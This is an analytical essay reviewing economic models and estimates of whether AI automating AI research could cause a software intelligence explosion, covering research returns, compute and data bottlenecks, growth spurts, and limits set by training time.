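Research in one field often helps another, and counts of papers or staff miss this. A count of papers on language, for example, leaves out the computer vision work that inspired the residual connections language models rely on, and a count of OpenAI's employees leaves out academics whose ideas the company used. According to Ho and Whitfill, correcting for this would probably raise r, because staff and computing power have likely grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If academic effort grew 1.5-fold a year and contributed as much as the laboratory's own, the r of 0.96 would rise to about 1.4. The correction would be smaller if academic ideas often fail to work in very large models, which universities cannot afford to train.

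Counting papers or people also treats them all as equal. If the average newcomer to a growing field is less productive than those already there, effort has grown more slowly than the head count, and the true r is higher than estimated. Staff numbers also include the many people laboratories have hired who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish separate figures for researchers, engineers and other staff.

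On the output side, most studies have only an average growth rate, but they need yearly figures. An average of threefold a year could describe steady progress or progress that began at twofold and ended at fourfold. Ho and Whitfill assumed constant progress but considered the evidence for it weak. They suggested that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped progress up. Companies have also published little about the computing power behind their models since 2024, so estimates are least certain for the years that matter most.

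A deeper problem is that software gains may depend on how much computing power is available. Analysts rarely observe better algorithms directly, so they work out how much of a model's improvement its extra training compute can explain and attribute the rest to software. This method is valid if an algorithm that doubles efficiency does so for models of every size. But Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved much more for large models than for small ones.

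Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the amount of training compute, and suppose capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 200 adds nothing until T also rises. The algorithms appear to improve quickly while both A and T are growing, but once T stops growing, better algorithms soon stop increasing capability.

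The evidence also allows a more hopeful reading. Laboratories expected to have more computing power every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that would get the most out of a fixed amount. They might have found many if they had looked. The historical record doesn't show which reading is right, because the leading laboratories have never stopped adding chips.

### Proposed experiments

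Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and propose experiments instead. One would measure how much software progress comes from better training data. If most of it does, they would consider a software explosion less likely. Past studies have tried to estimate this from published papers, in which algorithms and data changed together. Researchers could instead vary one at a time, by training the same model on old and new data, or by using old and new algorithms on the same data. But even a large role for data would not rule out an explosion, because AI systems may become good at filtering data and writing new training problems.

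Another experiment would give groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and record how much each group discovers. If groups with little computing power find nearly as many improvements as those with a lot, a shortage of it would do little to hold back automated research. Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in progressively larger ones. If most do, AI researchers could do much of their work with small experiments.

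The largest of these tests would need as much computing power as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. A laboratory could vary how much AI labour a team receives instead of how many people it has. Even more cheaply, it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers can be wrong, but their answers would add information missing from current public data.

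### A test based on current AI systems

The estimates so far describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also asked, in September 2026, whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself with people still doing much of the work. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. They then followed a gain in capability once round the loop, using three quantities:

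- The return to research effort, g_A/g_R. They set this to 1, because both efficiency and research effort had roughly tripled each year.
- The effect of efficiency on capability. Across past models, the ECI rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, or 6.5 points when it increases by a factor of e (about 2.7). Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.
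- The effect of capability on research effort. They had almost no data on this, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than 1. If the first two are 1 and 6.5, the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Suppose a laboratory's new model is one point better than its last. Gaining another point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, and with a return of 1, finding them takes about 15% more research effort. If the new model provides that much extra effort, the laboratory can gain the next point without hiring anyone or buying more chips.

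Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with the record of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later Anthropic survey, engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

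Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The engineers were also judging only their own work, which is just one input to research. If human labour accounts for a third of research effort, as one estimate of its share of training costs suggests, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total effort by only about 3% per point.

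The 15% threshold is as uncertain as r, because both depend on the same ratio of growth rates. If efficiency improves tenfold a year while effort triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% that the survey implies. If efficiency improves only 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18%. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough. They also expect the effect of capability on research to keep growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

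The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also published in September 2026, judged that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The survey figure of 9% implies a smaller gap of less than a factor of two. Using 3% instead gives a gap of about fivefold, at the lower end of Naam's range. Naam added that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

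### Whether progress has already accelerated

If AI were already speeding up its own development, one might expect progress to be accelerating. Naam saw no sign of this in September, but *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a later post on the economics blog that published his article, reports two analyses that found an acceleration.

In the first, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded that AI progress had sped up, but that each further gain took more research spending than the last. They also estimated that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but it does not by itself mean that r is below 1, as the record of chip research shows.

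The second is a METR report on Anthropic, based partly on unpublished company data. METR found that progress at Anthropic accelerated in late 2025, and that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%. METR used Anthropic's internal capability index rather than the public ECI, so outsiders cannot easily check the result or compare it with Naam's.

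Anthropic has since gone further, according to *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, a video Leighton Woodhouse made for The Midas Project, a group that campaigns on AI. Woodhouse reports that the company acknowledged its pace of progress could now be twice that of 2024–2025, which he says would largely meet Anthropic's own definition of recursive self-improvement. It is unclear from his wording whether the pace has doubled or only might have. A doubling would also have to last to be evidence of a self-sustaining loop, since a single breakthrough can speed up progress for a few months.

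Even a lasting acceleration caused by AI would not show that r is above 1, because laboratories have been giving AI agents far more computing power as well as better software. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An acceleration that depends on such increases could end when they do, whereas a software explosion has to continue on a fixed stock of chips.

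Acceleration also makes r harder to measure, because dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, g_R, is accurate only when progress is steady. When the growth rate of efficiency is itself rising, the estimate needs a correction, which is that rate of increase divided by βg_R, added to the simple ratio. Suppose the growth rate of efficiency is rising by 20% a year, β is 1, and research effort is growing as fast as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI. The correction is then 0.2/1.15, or about 0.17, which would raise their estimate from 0.96 to 1.13. But if spending on AI agents has made research effort grow much faster than before 2025, the simple ratio would be lower. Laboratories have published almost nothing about what they spend running these agents, so outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

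## Compute, data and human tasks as bottlenecks

An estimate of r from past data supports a prediction of an explosion only if r stays constant while AI labour multiplies and other inputs stay fixed. But research also needs chips for experiments, data for training and, for now, people. When a laboratory increases only one input, each addition usually contributes less than the last. The effective value of r then falls as the feedback loop continues, so progress that accelerates at first can later slow.

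### How a scarce input limits a plentiful one

How far r falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If a laboratory then uses 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2, and if it uses 0.5% more, σ is 0.5. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

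The standard formula with a constant σ combines computing power for experiments, K, and research labour, L, into research effort:

R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight on computing power, γ, lies between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the exponents are undefined, and R = K^γ L^(1−γ) replaces the formula. With equal weights, the formula simplifies to R = 2KL/(K + L) at σ = 0.5 and to R = (√K + √L)²/4 at σ = 2. The table shows how research effort changes as labour grows and computing power stays at 1.

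| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 32 | 266 |

No amount of labour can more than double research effort at σ = 0.5, whereas a thousand times the labour produces 266 times the effort at σ = 2. When labour doubles, the three columns differ by less than 10%, so a laboratory that had only doubled its staff could hardly tell which value of σ applied to it.

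In the AI loop, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β when labour is the only input. If labour is one of several inputs, λ times the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour must be greater than β. This elasticity starts at 0.5 in all three columns. At σ = 0.5, it falls to 0.09 after labour grows tenfold and to 0.01 after labour grows a hundredfold. At σ = 2, it rises to 0.76 and then 0.91 for the same increases.

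Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.4. The ratio then starts at 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. At σ = 2, the ratio rises towards 2.5 and the acceleration gets stronger. At σ = 0.5, the ratio falls below 1 once AI labour has grown by 50%.

### Measuring how well labour replaces computing power

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of computing power one of the strongest objections to a software explosion. If progress requires large experiments, AI researchers may eventually be unable to speed it up without more chips.

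Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this objection requires and then tried to test it. They assume an AI that can replace any human researcher and hold the stock of chips fixed, which leaves out any revenue that better AI might bring in to buy more. In the notation used so far, their conditions for an explosion are:

- If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β, so r must be above 1.
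- If σ is exactly 1, (1−γ)λ must be greater than β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative.

The last condition is strict because computing power caps research effort when σ is below 1. Progress can then accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. If they did, a human staff of constant size would also produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

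They estimated σ from the way AI companies responded to changing prices. If a laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, then

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w the wage and p the price of computing power. The slope of the line relating the two logarithms is σ. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per company per year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes.

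In a second version, they replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models:

E = xK/T

Here T is the computing power used for leading training runs, and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If K equals T and every test must be full-sized, a laboratory can run one experiment. If tests a thousandth of that size are just as informative, x is 1,000 and the laboratory can run a thousand experiments.

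This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that cannot replace each other at all. The two versions give different results because a unit of computing got cheaper, while a near-frontier experiment got more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. Laboratories spent a rising share of their budgets on computing power over the same period, which suggests that it can replace labour if its price was falling, but that laboratories cannot do without it if its price was rising.

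The data are weak for both versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would not change σ, but the ratio may also have changed over time.

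This is a particular problem for the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes (for a given x), and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. A constant number of experiments is also hard to reconcile with a σ of zero. If extra researchers were useless without more experiments, a laboratory that could not run more would have no reason to hire, yet OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their staff two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024.

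If raw computing power were the right input, as the first version assumes, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, but it lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero. The first version's estimate also fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, and a σ below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes.

Under their conditions, a σ of 0.89 rules out an explosion unless β is negative, but it would allow a very large acceleration first. With equal weights on the two inputs, the ceiling on research effort would be about 300 times its starting level, compared with twice at σ = 0.5. If λ is 1 and β is 0.4 as before, progress would keep accelerating until AI labour had grown about thirtyfold. Forecasts for the next few years that use a σ slightly below 1 are therefore closer to those that use a σ of 2 than to those that use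 a σ of zero.

### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

The choice between the two versions depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest models. Suppose a laboratory tests its ideas on models a thousandth the size of its largest one, and the largest model then becomes ten times as expensive to train. Cheaper chips let the laboratory run many more useful experiments, unless the tests must also become ten times as expensive. In that case, most of the extra computing power goes into making each test larger.

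Chan and colleagues accept that a software explosion looks impossible on the available data if experiments have to keep pace with leading models. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed for a leading training run. A laboratory with the same chips can then train a more advanced model, but its experiments have to keep up with that model, so the ratio K/T stays the same.

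Some evidence suggests that tests on small models miss large gains in training efficiency. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6-fold of that gain came from changes whose benefit depends on model size. A researcher who tested these changes only on small models might have discarded them.

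However, researchers already use scaling laws to predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these predictions. Better predictions would raise x. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, so it drops out of their conditions, but an AI that raised x tenfold would give a laboratory as many useful experiments as ten times the research compute. AI researchers could also choose experiments better. A laboratory that would otherwise have to test a hundred ideas to find one that works needs only ten experiments if it can rule out ninety ideas in advance. According to Chan and colleagues, in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

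An explosion may still be possible even if the number of near-frontier experiments stays flat. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate of r only slightly for fixed computing power because they believed software had already been improving without many more such experiments.

### Research tasks that still need people

Human labour can also become the scarce input if AI can do only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues report a July 2026 experiment in which METR gave AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Interviews with its human contributors suggested that a 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a run had cost a few thousand dollars in AI use and chips. The agents' results come from a single run on one narrow problem, so they show only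 that present agents can run out of improvements they can find.

More agents of the same quality would not have helped much, but a better agent might have. The standard growth equation cannot represent this difference, because it lets extra copies make up for lower quality.

Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. People can do any task, and AI can do a share of them, α. Capability means this share. Efficiency means how much work AI does on its own tasks per unit of computing power. An AI that writes better code at the same cost has therefore become more efficient rather than more capable. If X is the total supply of AI labour and L the human staff, the most research they can do together is

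R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ now measures how well one research task can make up for another, and is below 1. The formula holds as long as α is at most X/(L + X). Beyond that point, AI labour is so thinly spread that people start helping with tasks AI could do, and R is simply L + X. The table shows research output at σ = 0.5, where an output of 1 is what the human staff could do alone.

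| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the staff | AI labour 100 times the staff | AI labour 1,000 times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 |

If only efficiency improves, a laboratory moves along the top row. AI labour grows a hundredfold, but output rises only from 3.6 to 4, because people still have to do half of the tasks. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest part of a process comes to determine the speed of the whole. The human tasks cap output at L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), which is 4 when α is 50% and 100 when it is 90%.

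If only capability improves, the laboratory moves down the first column. AI takes over nearly all of the tasks, but output levels off at 11, with 1 unit of labour from the human staff and 10 from AI. A fixed number of chips running equally efficient software supplies the same total labour no matter how many tasks it does. With the number of chips fixed, only more efficient software adds to the AI workforce, as population growth adds to a human one.

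An explosion therefore requires AI labour and the ceiling to rise fast enough together, so Tadepalli calculates a return for each. The efficiency return, λη/β, is the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles:

λμ/((1−σ)β)

where μ is the percentage by which the human share of tasks shrinks when the technology level rises by 1%. Both returns must be above 1, and the smaller one determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run. AI never does all of the research in this model. An explosion is still possible because the human share can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

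### Estimates of the two returns

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at 1.07, from continuous growth rates of 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 for research staff. For the capability return, he starts with METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days from 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. He then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to convert the horizon into the share of research that needs people. On these figures, software alone shrinks the human share at a continuous rate of about 1.16 a year. Sustaining an explosion requires a rate of only 0.34 a year, so the capability return is 3.45.

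Both conditions hold at these central values, but the efficiency return is only just above 1. The 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different plausible values for the inputs. Both returns were above 1, as an explosion requires, in 49% of them. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli says the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and he considers the data too noisy to support a precise probability.

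The more robust result is that efficiency is the likely obstacle, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true pace of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs.

Tadepalli's growth rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The estimate with the most weight, 1.17, comes from the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed level of performance. Used alone, it would raise the efficiency return to 1.36. Another estimate, 0.09, counts only improvements that work at every scale and, used alone, would reduce the return to about 0.1. The 0.09 comes from spreading the 2.6-fold gain in Gundlach and colleagues' work over eleven years. The dispute about small experiments therefore affects the efficiency estimate, even though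 the model does not include experiments.

Tadepalli acknowledges that experimental compute is the model's largest omission. If research effort includes this compute and grew at 1.15 a year, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, the efficiency return drops to 0.80. A laboratory could meet both of Tadepalli's conditions and still run out of chips for testing ideas.

The capability result is less sensitive to uncertain assumptions than one might expect. Nobody has measured σ for AI research tasks, so Tadepalli took a value of 0.61 from the GATE model. Even if σ were zero, meaning that tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the capability return would be about 1.35. With σ at 0.61, the slower trend in time horizons since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, would give a return of about 2.3. But some short decisions, such as which experiment to run next, may be harder to automate than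 most tasks of the same length.

Recent evidence on such tasks is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of human and AI decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

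### Growth spurts

A bottleneck can appear inside the software, because a laboratory uses many algorithms and AI will probably improve some faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", periods of accelerating progress that end when AI has improved the easy parts.

Their example has two algorithms that a laboratory needs for the same job and whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two algorithms, overall efficiency, A, is given by

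1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose two algorithms each account for $50 million of a $100 million training run, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement lowers the total to $55 million, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. A hundredfold improvement lowers it to $50.5 million, a factor of 1.98. Even if the second algorithm became free, overall efficiency would only double.

At first, a 1% improvement in the second algorithm raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, which may be enough for the loop to accelerate. After a tenfold improvement, a further 1% adds only about 0.09%. The spurt ends unless AI also starts to improve the first algorithm, which can start a new spurt.

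A spurt also ends when an algorithm has little room left to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. A kernel that uses a chip at 50% of its potential can become at most twice as efficient.

They suggest that AI will help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster. Testing a new model architecture requires far more resources. Someone who measured r during a spurt of progress might therefore find it well above 1 and wrongly conclude that AI research as a whole could sustain the acceleration.

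### Acceleration in narrow abilities

Even a lasting acceleration in AI research might not spread to much else, because the feedback loop needs only the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress in these can accelerate while progress in broad capabilities slows, provided that each gain in algorithmic efficiency improves broad capabilities less than the one before.

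Suppose the growth exponent q for algorithmic efficiency is 1.3, so its growth rate rises by about 0.3% for each 1% rise in efficiency. At first, a 1% gain in efficiency also raises broad capability by 0.5%, but this effect shrinks by 0.5% of its current size with each further 1% gain. The growth rate of broad capability therefore falls by about 0.2% (0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2) for each 1% rise in efficiency. Broad capability never exceeds about 2.7 times its starting level, even though efficiency goes to infinity in finite time.

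Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it mainly in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, games and mathematics. The acceleration could later broaden if an AI that optimises benchmarks discovered a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples or keep learning after release.

### Running short of data

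Better algorithms may also be unable to replace training data. Developers have relied heavily on text from the internet, but Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that its supply will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028. Developers have also used examples of experts at work, but people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems that outperform them.

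Researchers disagree about how much this matters because they differ on what past algorithms achieved. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study that found most algorithmic progress to be "data-augmenting", meaning that it lets a model learn as much from less data. If most new algorithms do this, data should not become a bottleneck. They also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. On that view, a laboratory with brilliant AI researchers but no better data would improve slowly.

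Filtering internet text probably gives a one-time gain, according to Cunningham and colleagues. For example, a developer can remove duplicate pages from its training data only once. But developers can keep creating new problems for the later stages of training.

Models can already generate some of their own training data in mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that worked. AI research suits this method because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether training gets faster. In biology, a model may have to wait for a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. For Chan and colleagues, the key question is how widely the method works. If it works well only where checking is quick, a shortage of data would hold back AI's progress in other fields without stopping the AI research loop. This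 is one way a narrow acceleration could happen.

### Why scarcity does not make returns negative

In all of these models, a bottleneck reduces what an extra researcher adds, but never to less than nothing. In the formula for combining labour and computing power, one more unit of labour increases research effort by

(1−γ)(R/L)^(1/σ)

which is positive for any σ above zero. With equal weights, σ = 0.5 and computing power fixed at 1, the increase is 0.5 when labour is also 1. It falls to about 0.017 when labour is 10 and to 0.0002 when labour is 100. At σ = 0, where labour cannot replace computing power at all, the marginal return drops to exactly zero once there are more researchers than the experiments can occupy. The extra researchers are idle, but they do no damage.

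Capability also keeps rising if research effort stops growing at twice its starting level, just as it would with a research staff of constant size. If λ and β both equal 1, for example, A gains the same number of points every year, twice as many as without the extra AI labour.

A laboratory can still slow its progress by using too many of its chips to run AI researchers. Suppose it has two units of computing power to divide between AI researchers and experiments. At σ = 0.5, an equal split gives a research effort of 1. If the laboratory instead assigns 1.8 units to AI researchers and 0.2 to experiments, it has 80% more AI researchers, but research effort falls to 0.36. The loss comes from running fewer experiments, and the laboratory can reverse it by moving chips back to experiments.

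## Feedback time and ceilings on capability

A laboratory with plenty of chips, data and researchers still needs time to turn an improvement into a better system, and it may eventually run out of improvements. The standard growth equation omits both limits. If each improvement takes time to implement, capability can become infinite at a finite date only if that delay shrinks towards zero. Returns to research eventually fall to zero if capability has a ceiling.

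### Accelerating growth that stays finite

On a power law, growth that is faster than exponential always makes A infinite at some finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Ord asks whether the same is true of other growth laws. He replaces kA^q with an unspecified function:

dA/dt = f(A)

He requires only that f is positive at every level from the starting point up, so that A never stops rising. A system at level A gains f(A) points a year, so it needs dA/f(A) years to make a small gain dA. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

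t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, A becomes infinite at t*. Otherwise, A eventually passes every level but stays finite at every date.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, as when f(A) = kA log A. The growth rate is then k log A, which rises with A. A system that starts at 100 and at first gains 20 points a year reaches 10,000 after 16 years. Its level is squared every 16 years, so it reaches 100 million after 32 years and 10 quadrillion after 48. Its first doubling takes 3.2 years, its tenth 1.4 years and its hundredth about 11 weeks. But the doubling times shrink only about as fast as the terms of the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., whose sum grows without limit. Under a power law with q above 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, so A becomes infinite in finite time.

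Ord describes one way this growth law could arise. If each of A AI researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work, their total output is proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had already preferred A log A to powers above 1, since he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Such growth is rare among smooth equations, however. Squaring the logarithm produces a singularity again, and a little duplicated work or growing difficulty could make growth slower than exponential. This kind of growth becomes far more common once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

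### Improvement in discrete steps

If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, feedback raises the volume in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is so short that a smooth equation describes it well. The steps in AI research can last months or years. Ord therefore treats the loop as a series of rounds. Round n takes a generation time of T_n and raises A by ΔA_n. His theorem gives the conditions for a singularity:

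A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite.

A feedback loop can raise capability without limit in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time and their gains add up to more than any fixed number. A loop that fails one condition cannot make up for it by exceeding the other.

A fixed generation time always fails the first condition. If each round takes three months, only 20 rounds fit into five years. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total gain is finite, however large. The table applies this to the earlier system with q = 2, which starts at 100 and initially improves by 20 points a year. In the last two columns, the system improves only at the end of each round, at the pace set by its level when the round began.

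| Year | Continuous improvement | Three-month rounds | One-year rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 167 | 161 | 149 |
| 4 | 500 | 379 | 268 |
| 5 | no finite value | 955 | 411 |
| 6 | – | 19,400 | 749 |
| 7 | – | about 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1,870 |

The system with one-year rounds passes 55 million in year 10. Both systems grow much faster than exponentially, but neither ever becomes infinite.

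Generation time differs from doubling time, which can fall towards zero while generation time stays the same. In the last three months of year 7, the system with three-month rounds doubles almost 27 times, or once every 3.4 days on average, but completes only one round of the loop.

Whether a loop reaches infinity may matter less in practice than how fast it grows before then. Ord compares two loops. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The first never has a singularity because its rounds don't shrink quite fast enough, while the second has one after about 101 years. If A starts at 1 in both, after a little over two years it has more than 600 digits in the first loop and has reached only 3 in the second. The second needs another six decades to reach 100, so the loop without a singularity is the greater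 concern for the next few years.

### Faster chips that design faster chips

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop with a shrinking generation time. As Ord summarises it, the loop works like Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on the computers they design, except that AI does the work. Speed doubles after 2 years, then after 1 more year, then after another half a year and so on, becoming infinite after 4 years.

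The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that progress need not be this fast. Suppose the first generation takes 2 years and the nth is n² times as fast, so that the second is 4 times as fast and the third 9 times. Infinitely many generations then take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, a thousand generations take 15 years, and the total time has no limit. Moravec put the boundary between finite and unlimited total time at speeds that grow just faster than n log n, close to where Ord found it for smooth growth.

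Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling instead took 15% more work than the last, as in the history of chip density, speed would still become infinite, but after 4.7 years instead of 4. Manufacturing is a more serious obstacle, because a company has to build and test each new generation of chips, and faster thinking shortens only part of that process.

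### The time needed to retrain a model

Improving software doesn't require waiting for new factories, but a developer may still have to train each new system from scratch. Eth and Davidson count this among the main obstacles to a software explosion, because training a leading model can take several months in a large data centre. They expect it to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

Part of their reasoning is that some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools or brief fine-tuning, need no long training run. Developers can also shorten the runs. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer could make training three times as fast and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a stronger model. The current length of training runs is also partly a choice, because developers weigh finishing early against the price of computing power. If progress were so fast that new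 models soon became obsolete, developers would have good reason to finish sooner.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025) roughly estimates the delay. Suppose that, if retraining took no time, software efficiency would have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled. To double the pace of the whole loop, a developer must also halve its training time. It can use one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, so the pace doubles after six doublings instead of five.

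In the growth equation, a pace that doubles every N doublings corresponds to q = 1 + 1/N. Retraining raises N from 5 to 6, which lowers q from 1.2 to about 1.17. The effect is larger in a steeper explosion, where N rises from 1 to 2 and q falls from 2 to 1.5. In the earlier example with q = 1.39, the same adjustment gives 1.28 and lengthens the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23. On this account, retraining slows the acceleration but cannot stop it, because q stays above 1 for any positive N.

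That estimate assumes developers have been shortening their training runs all along. Forethought also modelled full automation arriving suddenly, while training runs are still long. The table gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite. The rows also differ in starting pace, with the first doubling taking 1.4, 1.2 and 0.5 months.

| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | No retraining | 30-day first training run | 100-day first training run |
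|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. But every figure in the table is the date of a singularity, so the model must allow retraining to become faster without limit. By Ord's theorem, any minimum training time would prevent a singularity.

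### A minimum generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can already redesign its own harness, the software around the model, in seconds. But the harness is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and Ord expects gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a replacement for today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

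Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth becomes linear if each round adds the same number of points, and exponential if each adds the same percentage, which Ord considers plausible. If no generation in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months, the first four would take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later one would take 3 months. At year 4, when computer speed reaches infinity in the original model, computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed would multiply by 16 every year.

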